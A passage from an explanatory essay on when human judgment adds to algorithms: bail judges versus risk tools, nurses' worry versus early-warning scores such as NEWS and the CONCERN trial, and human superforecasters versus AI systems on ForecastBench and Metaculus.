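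These results are harder to interpret than the bail studies because supervision is meant to change what people do. If closer supervision reduces crime for everyone, officers could get the first result by choosing people at random. The second result is more interesting because, if supervision works, reducing it should lead to more arrests unless officers picked people who didn't need it. With only 941 people, though, an increase of a few percentage points could go undetected.

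### Finding the good judges in advance

If a tenth of judges can improve on the algorithm, a court would want to identify them. Their success is not just luck, because judges who do better in earlier cases tend to do better in later ones. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after accounting for statistical noise. A judge whose earlier cases suggested they were one point worse than the algorithm was on average about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

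A single judge is much harder to assess with confidence. The average judge in the study heard about 600 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16 percent, her rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, as large as the stronger group's average advantage. To reduce that error to half the advantage, she would need to hear nearly 2,900 cases, which would take about 16 years at the same pace, and the city would probably have replaced the tool by then.

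A judge's background doesn't help much either in predicting who belongs to the stronger group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but this was the only one of eight traits with a statistically significant link, and only barely. Years of experience, political party and a law degree weren't useful predictors, and neither was the number of overrides. A bail court that restricted the judges who overrule most often could therefore restrict good judges along with bad ones. In hiring, however, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), whom Angelova and colleagues cite, found that managers who often overruled the recommendations ended up with worse employees.

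The court could also try to make every judge more careful, but public pressure seems a poor way to do this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

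Even a perfect list of good judges would reduce misconduct only modestly. The averages for the two groups imply that the stronger judges heard about a fifth of the cases. Letting only those judges overrule the tool would lower misconduct by about a third of a percentage point compared with having every judge follow it. The reduction would probably be smaller, because some of those judges were lucky. Stopping the weaker judges from overruling the tool would reduce misconduct much more.

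It may be more useful to find out what the stronger judges are looking at. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding that information to the algorithm and giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who later got into trouble. The city could add questions about drug problems and money to the interview before the hearing, just as a hospital could add a question about blood thinners.

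## What do doctors and nurses notice that early-warning scores miss?

A nurse on a hospital ward has several advantages over a bail judge. She sees the same patient many times in a shift, she can ask questions and look again, and she often learns within a day whether she was right to worry. Her judgment can also be compared with an early-warning score, a mechanical rule that turns vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, into points. Staff call for help when the total is high enough.

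One widely used version is the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS. Suppose a woman is recovering from surgery. The points in this example come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 |
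| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.4 °C | 0 |

Her total of 4 is still low risk in the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017). A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent response, and 7 or more requires a team with critical-care skills. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), staff need to measure her again only every four to six hours, and the nurse decides whether to tell anyone. If her pulse rose to 111, her total would be 5, and the nurse would have to request an urgent assessment.

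Suppose the woman was chatting at breakfast, but by noon she looks grey, stares past the nurse and answers in single words. She is still alert, so none of this adds a point. Any patient on extra oxygen gets 2 points, whether the flow is low or high, so if the nurse has to keep turning up the oxygen to hold her saturation at 96 percent, she is getting worse but her score stays the same. Nurses typically write a comment beside the reading to alert doctors to this, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021). A patient having a heart attack can also have a NEWS below 5, according to the commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*.

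Doctors call their overall impression of a patient gestalt. It can draw on anything they see or hear, with no fixed weights. Nurse concern is a nurse's worry that a patient is deteriorating, which she may record before the vital signs cross the score's limit. Under the NEWS guideline, concern should always override the score if staff think a patient needs more care (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024, *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning*). This override can add calls to the team but not cancel them. A nurse who feels calm about a patient with 7 points still has to call, whereas a bail judge can release someone the algorithm would jail. The added calls include false alarms.

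### Worried nurses

*Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2016) tested nurses' worry, alone and combined with an early-warning score, on three surgical wards of a teaching hospital. Once per shift, and whenever they became worried, nurses recorded whether they were worried and checked for nine signs that often prompt worry. These signs, which form the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, include shivering, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery, the patient's own sense of being unwell, and changes in breathing, circulation or mental state. Of 3,522 patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive care or a high-dependency unit.

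| What the prediction used | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Worry | 0.81 |
| Nine signs | 0.85 |
| Early-warning score from vital signs | 0.86 |
| Nine signs and worry | 0.87 |
| Nine signs and early-warning score | 0.91 |

The nurses' observations alone ranked patients slightly worse than the early-warning score did. But adding them to the score raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.91, which cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs of patients by about a third. Some of that gain would probably disappear with new patients, because the model fitted nine signs to only 102 events.

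The nurses also seem to have worried early. In *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017), the same team studied patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly. Nurses had expressed worry significantly more often about those who later deteriorated than about those who did not.

Haegdorens and colleagues report a more dramatic result from a Belgian hospital, where nurses rated nine signs, such as altered skin color or a staring gaze, for 313 patients. Ten of the patients died, needed a resuscitation call or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours. The last row below is calculated from the study's figures.

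| When to call | Events caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NEWS of 5 or more | 3 | 8 |
| Nurses' scale of 5 or more | 9 | 22 |
| Either one | 10 | 28 |

Using both rules instead of the nurses' scale alone catches one more patient and produces seven more alarms. Using both makes sense if the hospital is willing to check more than seven patients to find one in danger. But with ten events, one patient changes the hit rate by ten percentage points. The nurses also didn't rate every patient on the ward, and being worried about a patient was an accepted reason to fill in the form, so the sample may contain too many patients who were obviously ill.

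Larger samples give a better idea of how often nurses' worry is a false alarm. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, rate their worry on a five-point scale over 31,159 patient-shifts. Ratings above 2 were about 18 times as common before a transfer to intensive care as at other times. This is a strong signal, but transfers are rare. If a transfer follows one shift in 200, about eleven out of twelve such ratings will be false alarms.

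Nurses don't call the doctor about every worry, however. In *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, they expressed worry 605 times about patients with normal vital signs but called only 62 times. More than half of those calls led to an intervention the patient needed. The nurses were evidently selective, so requiring a call for every worry would have meant almost ten times as many calls, probably with a much lower share of useful ones.

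In most of these studies, a nurse's worry can help cause the outcome it is meant to predict. Of the 102 events in Douw's studies, 97 were transfers and five were deaths. If a nurse is worried and a doctor moves the patient to intensive care to be safe, the researchers count a correct prediction, even if the patient would have been fine on the ward. The same bias favors early-warning scores, because a high score also triggers a call. There can also be a bias in the other direction because, as Rossetti and colleagues note, some patients at risk are treated in time and never have the event, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Counting only deaths would reduce the first problem, but five deaths are too few for a useful comparison.

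### Gut feelings about sick children

General practice is a harder setting because serious illness is much rarer there. A 2012 study led by Ann Van den Bruel covered 3,890 children who had seen a doctor in Flanders. The doctors judged how ill each child was on clinical grounds, and also noted whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. Of the 3,369 children they judged not to be severely ill, six later went into hospital with a serious infection.

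The British doctors' magazine Pulse reported that acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six serious infections and raised 44 false alarms. The doctors had a bad feeling about 46 of these children, of whom about one in 23 turned out to have a serious infection, compared with about one in 830 of the rest. For a disease like meningitis, 22 unnecessary checks per child caught may be worthwhile, but the whole benefit comes from two children. The study also compared the doctors' gut feeling with their own clinical assessment, so it doesn't show whether the feeling would have improved a formula.

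Later studies were less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections at 244 English practices. Doctors who felt something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and sent more children to hospital. But once the researchers accounted for other factors, gut feeling did not predict which children would come back sicker. The feeling was related to signs a doctor can record, such as fever, fast breathing and wheezing, so it may have held little information beyond them. It's also possible that the extra treatment prevented some children from getting worse.

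*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* also found that a bad feeling had limited value, especially from doctors still in training. Doctors' sense of reassurance was more useful, because it predicted that a child did not have such an infection. NEWS doesn't use this kind of information, since staff can't lower a patient's score for looking well.

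Doctors' gut feelings come partly from the parents. *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* reports that parental concern was the factor most strongly associated with a doctor's gut feeling in the Flemish data. A parent knows how the child behaved during earlier illnesses, which the doctor can't see in a ten-minute visit. A practice could ask every parent whether this illness seems different and record the answer. However, the study that found doctors' gut feeling to be of limited value also found little value in parental concern.

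Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that includes the doctor's feeling about the child. A child is at low risk if the doctor has no bad feeling, the child isn't short of breath, the temperature is no higher than 39.5 °C, and the child, if aged between one and two and a half, doesn't have diarrhea. The rule catches 97 percent of serious infections and correctly clears 87 percent of the other children. If five children in 1,000 have a serious infection, it will catch nearly all of them and raise about 130 false alarms. The rule is therefore good for reassuring parents, but it's a poor way to decide which children to send to hospital.

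### Sepsis and blood clots

In an emergency department, doctors have to recognize sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before most test results arrive. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024) covered 2,484 visits by critically ill patients to an American hospital. The researchers excluded injuries and cases with an obvious diagnosis. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, a senior doctor marked the likelihood of sepsis on a line from 0 to 100. Eleven percent of the patients left the hospital with a sepsis diagnosis.

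The doctors' marks had an AUC of 0.90. Four standard screening scores, including MEWS (an early-warning score similar to NEWS), reached only 0.66 or 0.67. Waiting until an hour after arrival made no meaningful difference.

The standard scores were easy to beat. A pulse of 120 adds points whether the cause is an infection, bleeding or a heart problem, but a doctor can ask about a cough or look at an infected wound. The researchers also fitted a regression model that selected the most useful facts from the data available at 15 minutes. It reached 0.84, closing about three quarters of the gap between the standard scores and the doctors. A model that also used the doctor's notes might close more of it.

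The outcome may also have favored the doctors, because hospital doctors decide who gets a diagnosis of sepsis, and a first impression can influence which tests they order and what they write down later. Even so, a six-point lead over a model fitted to the hospital's own data is better evidence for human judgment than most of the studies Grove and Meehl counted. The researchers don't report a combined forecast, but when a person predicts better than a model, the best combination of the two always gives the person some weight.

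Doctors also have to estimate the probability of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, before they order a scan. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, reports that in a few studies experienced doctors sorted patients into low, moderate and high risk about as accurately as the standard rules did. The accuracy of inexperienced doctors is less certain.

The comparison with those rules is complicated because one of them, the Wells score, includes the doctor's judgment. It gives 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery or immobility, and 3 if the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely than an embolism. A patient with a fast pulse who had an operation last week has 3 points without the doctor's opinion, which makes an embolism "unlikely". The doctor's opinion can raise the score to 6, which makes an embolism "likely". *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic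 performances of four clinical probability models* warns that this item may lead two doctors to score the same patient differently. The revised Geneva score avoids this inconsistency by using only objective facts, as *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* explains, but it also leaves out whatever else the doctor knows.

Another rule, called PERC, applies only when a doctor's first impression is that an embolism is unlikely. If eight simple checks are then clear, *Advances in the diagnosis of acute pulmonary embolism* advises against looking any further. Without that first impression, a hospital would have no basis for deciding when to use the rule.

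### A score made from nurses' record-keeping

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) infers nurses' worry from the records they already keep, so they don't have to spend time filling in a worry scale every shift. The version that Rossetti and colleagues describe tracks how often nurses measured each vital sign in the previous 12 hours, whether they did so at unusual times, and whether they added comments. It also counts medicines that nurses gave as needed or withheld, and searches their notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or a general concern.

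Suppose a nurse checks a patient's blood pressure at three in the morning, although no rule requires it, finds a normal systolic pressure of 120, and writes a comment. NEWS adds no points because the reading is normal. CONCERN doesn't use the measured values, but it counts the extra measurement, the unusual hour and the comment, all of which suggest that the nurse had a reason to check.

Rossetti and colleagues put CONCERN, NEWS and MEWS into one statistical model to see what each added to the others. The model estimated the hazard (the risk at a given moment) of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency team call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The hazard was 6.7 times as high for patients with a high CONCERN score, compared with 1.7 times for a high MEWS and 1.6 times for a high NEWS. So the nurses' behavior contained a lot of information that the two vital-sign scores lacked.

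The team also found that a high CONCERN score distinguished patients who would have an event 48 hours later from other patients about as well as a high NEWS or MEWS did for events six hours later. The often-repeated claim that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier comes from this comparison, which doesn't show that each patient's warning came 42 hours sooner.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues then tested whether showing the score to staff helps patients, in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024). *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. It ran for a year at each of two health systems in the northeastern United States, in 74 hospital units. In 37 randomly chosen units, nurses and doctors saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name, updated hourly. The other 37 continued as usual. The analysis covered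 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

| First event during the stay | Units with CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

The hazard of death was 36 percent lower in the units with CONCERN. There, 0.55 percent of patients died instead of 0.95 percent, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The average stay was 6.6 days instead of 7.2. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not change measurably.

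The rise in transfers to intensive care fits the explanation Rossetti and colleagues prefer, that doctors learned earlier which patients were in trouble and moved them sooner. But it also makes the death figures harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so it didn't count deaths that came after a transfer to intensive care. Judging by the hazard ratios, there were roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than there would have been under usual care. The uncounted deaths could explain part of the benefit, but they could explain all of it only if nearly every extra patient transferred had died.

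This is still the strongest evidence that nurses know something useful, because the trial randomly assigned which units saw the score, and staff can't lower the death rate just by worrying. It is weaker evidence that CONCERN beats other scores, since no units in the trial tested a different new score. Both sites are also large urban health systems, and the trial took place during the pandemic.

Accurate warnings don't always help patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes an earlier randomized trial of 19,116 patients in which a score identified those at high risk of death or transfer, but alerting a nurse manager did not improve outcomes. The CONCERN icon, by contrast, appeared on the patient list that the whole team saw at login, including the doctors who could order treatment. Staff also need somewhere to send the patients. Liu, a clinician who admired the CONCERN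 trial, advises hospitals to add intensive-care beds before adopting the system.

### Keeping the observations independent

CONCERN needs both the nurse, who collects information, and the algorithm, which combines it. Grove and Meehl were happy to accept this division of labor. The nurse never states a forecast, and she may not have one in mind when she decides to check a patient again. In most cases, she already knows that the patient is at risk, and people who rarely read her notes learn it from the score. Rossetti said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without the nurses' decisions.

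A hospital could therefore take the final decision away from nurses and still need them to judge for themselves when to check on patients. If a busy nurse sees a green icon and skips an extra check she would otherwise have made, the record contains fewer entries and the icon stays green. If enough nurses do this, the score will partly reflect its own earlier values. A red icon could also prompt extra checks that keep it red. When Rossetti and colleagues showed prototypes to 17 nurses and six doctors, some worried that the system would encourage over-reliance on computers and reduce time with patients.

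Automation could weaken the signal too. If a sensor measures the pulse every minute, a measurement at three in the morning no longer means that a nurse was concerned. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to write more comments in that case, and plan to adapt the model. The signal can also arrive late, because nurses sometimes enter several hours of records at once. And a nurse with too many patients may have no time for extra checks, which could make her patients look safe. So a nurse should still be able to call for help directly, whatever color the icon is.

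It's less clear how much nurses would add to the best current scores. Douw and Haegdorens compared nurses' judgment with simple sums of vital signs, and other simple rules may predict better than those sums. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues conclude in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration outperforms the National Early Warning Score* that a simple system with a low threshold for calling is probably more effective than adding up points. A nurse's worry would add less to a machine-learning model that follows trends in vital signs and laboratory results and also uses the nurses' notes.

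Trials of such models are under way. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for one at several South Korean hospitals. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomized trials from September 2026, cautions that results may depend on how staff respond to warnings as well as on the algorithm's accuracy. A hospital could find out what its nurses add only if they recorded their worry before seeing the AI's score.

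## Do human forecasters still add accuracy now that AI forecasts about as well?

Companies that forecast demand for their products often keep both the computer's forecast and the human's, whereas hospitals rarely record a nurse's opinion and an algorithm's score separately for every patient. A computer predicts next month's sales from past sales, a planner changes the numbers she disagrees with, and a month later the company knows which forecast was closer.

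### Planners who change the computer's forecast

In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones, which also went in the wrong direction more often.

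One would expect this if planners have private information about some products and tinker with the rest. Suppose the computer predicts sales of 1,000 tubs of yogurt. A planner who knows that a supermarket has booked a half-price promotion might raise the forecast to 1,600 and be roughly right. If she raises it to 1,030 because 1,000 looks a bit low, she is probably adding noise. Fildes and colleagues attribute the problems with upward changes to optimism, and they built models to correct for it. A company whose planners usually raise forecasts by twice as much as they should could apply half of each increase.

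The planners saw the computer's forecast first, so these are overrides rather than independent judgments. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) also tested overrides, at a car-parts retailer. Merchants' overrides lowered profitability by almost 6 percent on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Such products have little sales history, so the merchants may well have had information about them that was missing from the tool's data.

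People used to face less competition from algorithms in forecasting world events. Past sales can be used to predict future sales, but there is no similar data for predicting whether a government will fall. The relevant information is often in the news, which language models can read and earlier formulas couldn't.

### Parity on ForecastBench

AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts, compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that median in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41,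 so a gap that large would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. AI systems caught up on these in May 2026. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. These more often call for judgment about one-off events. By July, Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Progress was faster than expected. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points and projected overall parity in November 2026.

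However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, but no results appear to be out as of early December.

Besides the date, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. It also considers many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, too easy to answer from databases. These are reasonable complaints about what the test measures, but one feature of the design helps the humans.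 A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that a single AI has to compete with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members.

Good Judgment's most important objection is that a forecaster can get a good Brier score on ForecastBench by copying a good market price, without contributing anything. ForecastBench provides the current market price, which serves as a probability. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

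In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market's own. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This was a hard test because the price the forecasters saw was ten days older. But about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard also scored no better than repeating that older price would have. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to showing that they could beat the market. The superforecasters had seen the price too, and one wrote that 36 percent seemed "about right". Still, on the 57 market questions with known outcomes, their median scored better than the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with 0.100.

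A forecast that is no more accurate than the market price can still add information to it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, measures how much. It fits a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the forecast as a second input and checks how much the fit improves. Adding a superforecaster's forecasts raised the probability the formula gave to what happened by about 9 percent (as a geometric average), while adding a language model's raised it by about 0.1 percent. Models from 2026 added no more than those from 2024.

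The difference is large, but the superforecasters' figure comes from one round with 56 market questions. Most of the models were also general-purpose models that ForecastBench ran itself. Systems that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, so the result may not apply to the systems that have caught up with superforecasters.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of an old human baseline. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes its spring contest of 99 shared questions. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, had three days for each question. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses one of Good Judgment's complaints. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots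 by their results on other questions and combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

For an event that happens, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the Pros said 80 percent and the bots said 72, the bots score −10.5. Zero means that the two sides did equally well. The average scores so far are:

| Contest | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
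| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. The Pros have won every time, but their last two wins were so small that they could have been luck. The 95 percent confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots might already have been slightly better in the spring. In July, Good Judgment cited these contests as evidence that people were well ahead, which was true of the results available at the time.

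The best individual forecasters have stayed competitive with AI for longer. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, and in the summer four did. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

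Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. It remains unclear how well AI does on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts (e.g. how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash). Most tournaments also use questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

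### Many models, similar mistakes

People can still improve a combined forecast even if the best of them are only about as accurate as the best AI systems, provided that their errors differ enough from the AI's. How useful they are depends partly on whether other AI systems could provide the same variety more cheaply.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 old Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters with errors this correlated reduces the error variance by only 15 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, within the 0.1 to 0.3 range Spiro cites for human forecasters, the reduction would be 53 percent.

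The true contrast is probably smaller. Some correlation is unavoidable on yes-or-no questions, as it was for GPT-5 and the human experts. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, where this unavoidable correlation may have mattered less. Spiro also asked the models for a single number without letting them search for news, and all three models are now old.

Newer models also tend to agree with each other. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested five models on 113 questions. They used a score on which always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a smaller model that they had trained specifically to forecast gained about 2.7 points.

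Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question. The best combination had two from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out made the result 1.7 points worse, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse. They chose the combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the reported gains are probably too high.

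Adding bots to a team without regard to their quality doesn't make it more accurate. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26.

### Does adding people to the AI help?

The clearest evidence that human and AI forecasts contain different information comes from the AIA Forecaster, a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. In *AIA Forecaster: Technical Report* (2025), Alur and colleagues tested it on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. It was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. Like the doctor in the hospital example, the AI was the weaker forecaster but still added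 information.

Market prices are harder for AI to match than the forecasts of a general crowd. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as that of a crowd of some 900 people. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of models had roughly twice the market's Brier score, where lower is better. It attributes the difference to how the people worked, since those in Schoenegger's crowd were generalists with no special stake in being accurate, while market traders choose questions they know about, bet repeatedly, and react to news and to one another.

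The AIA result also shows that the market improved the AI's forecasts, but this was easy because the market was more accurate. It is harder to say whether people still add anything to an AI that forecasts as well as they do.

Schoenegger and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 percent. Averaging the human and AI forecasts worked even better. Both models are from 2023 and were much weaker than today's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a more recent study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. That study used news headlines chosen to bring out prejudice, so it is weak evidence about forecasting.

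In a test with real forecasts, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining human and AI judgment. People and language models ranked 30 crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise. The rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. Combining them with the best human expert's rankings lowered the correlation to 0.67, and no other pairing of a person with a model helped either. The human rankings were much less accurate than Gemini's, so giving them substantial weight would probably reduce accuracy. Thirty projects are also too few to detect a small improvement from a better-chosen weight.

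No published study appears to have taken the best AI systems of late 2026, added forecasts from top human forecasters who had not seen the AI's answers, and measured the change in error on new questions. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The argument is plausible, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

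Metaculus's contests come closest to a direct test. Wilson compared the Pros with the bots in the spring contest but didn't score a combined forecast. The published results still allow a rough estimate of how one would have scored. If the Pros gave a 60 percent chance to something that happened and the bots gave it 50 percent, the average, 55 percent, would score 0.4 points higher than the midpoint of the two teams' scores. The average never scores below that midpoint, and the gain grows as the teams disagree more.

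The width of the confidence interval suggests that the spring teams typically differed by about as much as in this example. If so, a plain average of their forecasts would have scored about 1 point higher than the bots and roughly the same as the Pros. In the summer the teams were almost tied and seem to have disagreed more, so an average would probably have beaten both by about a point.

A gain of one point means giving about 1 percent more probability to what happened, for example 60.6 percent instead of 60. Achieving this would take ten professionals up to three days per question, which could be worthwhile for a central bank deciding on interest rates, but not for a shop ordering umbrellas. The estimate also suggests that people added something that more bots did not, since enlarging the bot team beyond a handful brought no improvement. But the Pros may have consulted AI models, so their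 contribution may not have been purely human.

Combining human and AI forecasts may help less as AI improves, because more accurate models also produce forecasts closer to the human consensus. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* cites work by Jeddi and colleagues (2026) on this problem.

### When everyone asks the same model

People's forecasts can also become more like the models' forecasts. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of an event, and each is wrong by about 20 points, in unrelated directions. Their average is typically wrong by only 2 points. Now they all consult the same AI model, whose estimate is 10 points too high, and each moves halfway toward it. Each person's typical error falls to about 11 points, so everyone has a good reason to consult the model. But the average is now about 5 points too high, because every forecast includes half of the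 model's error, and averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share.

In real crowds, people's errors are less independent than this. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average is typically wrong by about 9 points before they consult the model and about 7 afterwards. So a shared model can improve a crowd's forecast, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs.

Spiro found some evidence that human and AI errors are related. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to overestimate the probability of the same kinds of events as the models later did. On technology questions, both were too high by an average of 25 percentage points. Models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up the same misconceptions, and someone who consults one could mistake a repeated human error for an independent opinion. However, the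 comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

Spiro also tested whether forecasters had begun to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect as people learned more about what was going to happen. This is weak evidence that forecasters stayed independent, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts date from early 2023, when few people had reason to trust a chatbot's predictions.

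By 2026, AI systems can copy human forecasts, and people can copy the AI's. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market prices. If traders consult such systems, they may mistake a repetition of the market price for independent support for it.

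When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung sharply toward pricing in an end to the Federal Reserve's rate increases. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. An AI that followed the market would have been wrong. This is only one episode, though, and Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts, chose it.

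## Do people catch an algorithm's mistakes when they see its answer?

Outside forecasting contests, people usually see the algorithm's answer before they decide, and their employers count on them to catch its mistakes. Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others.

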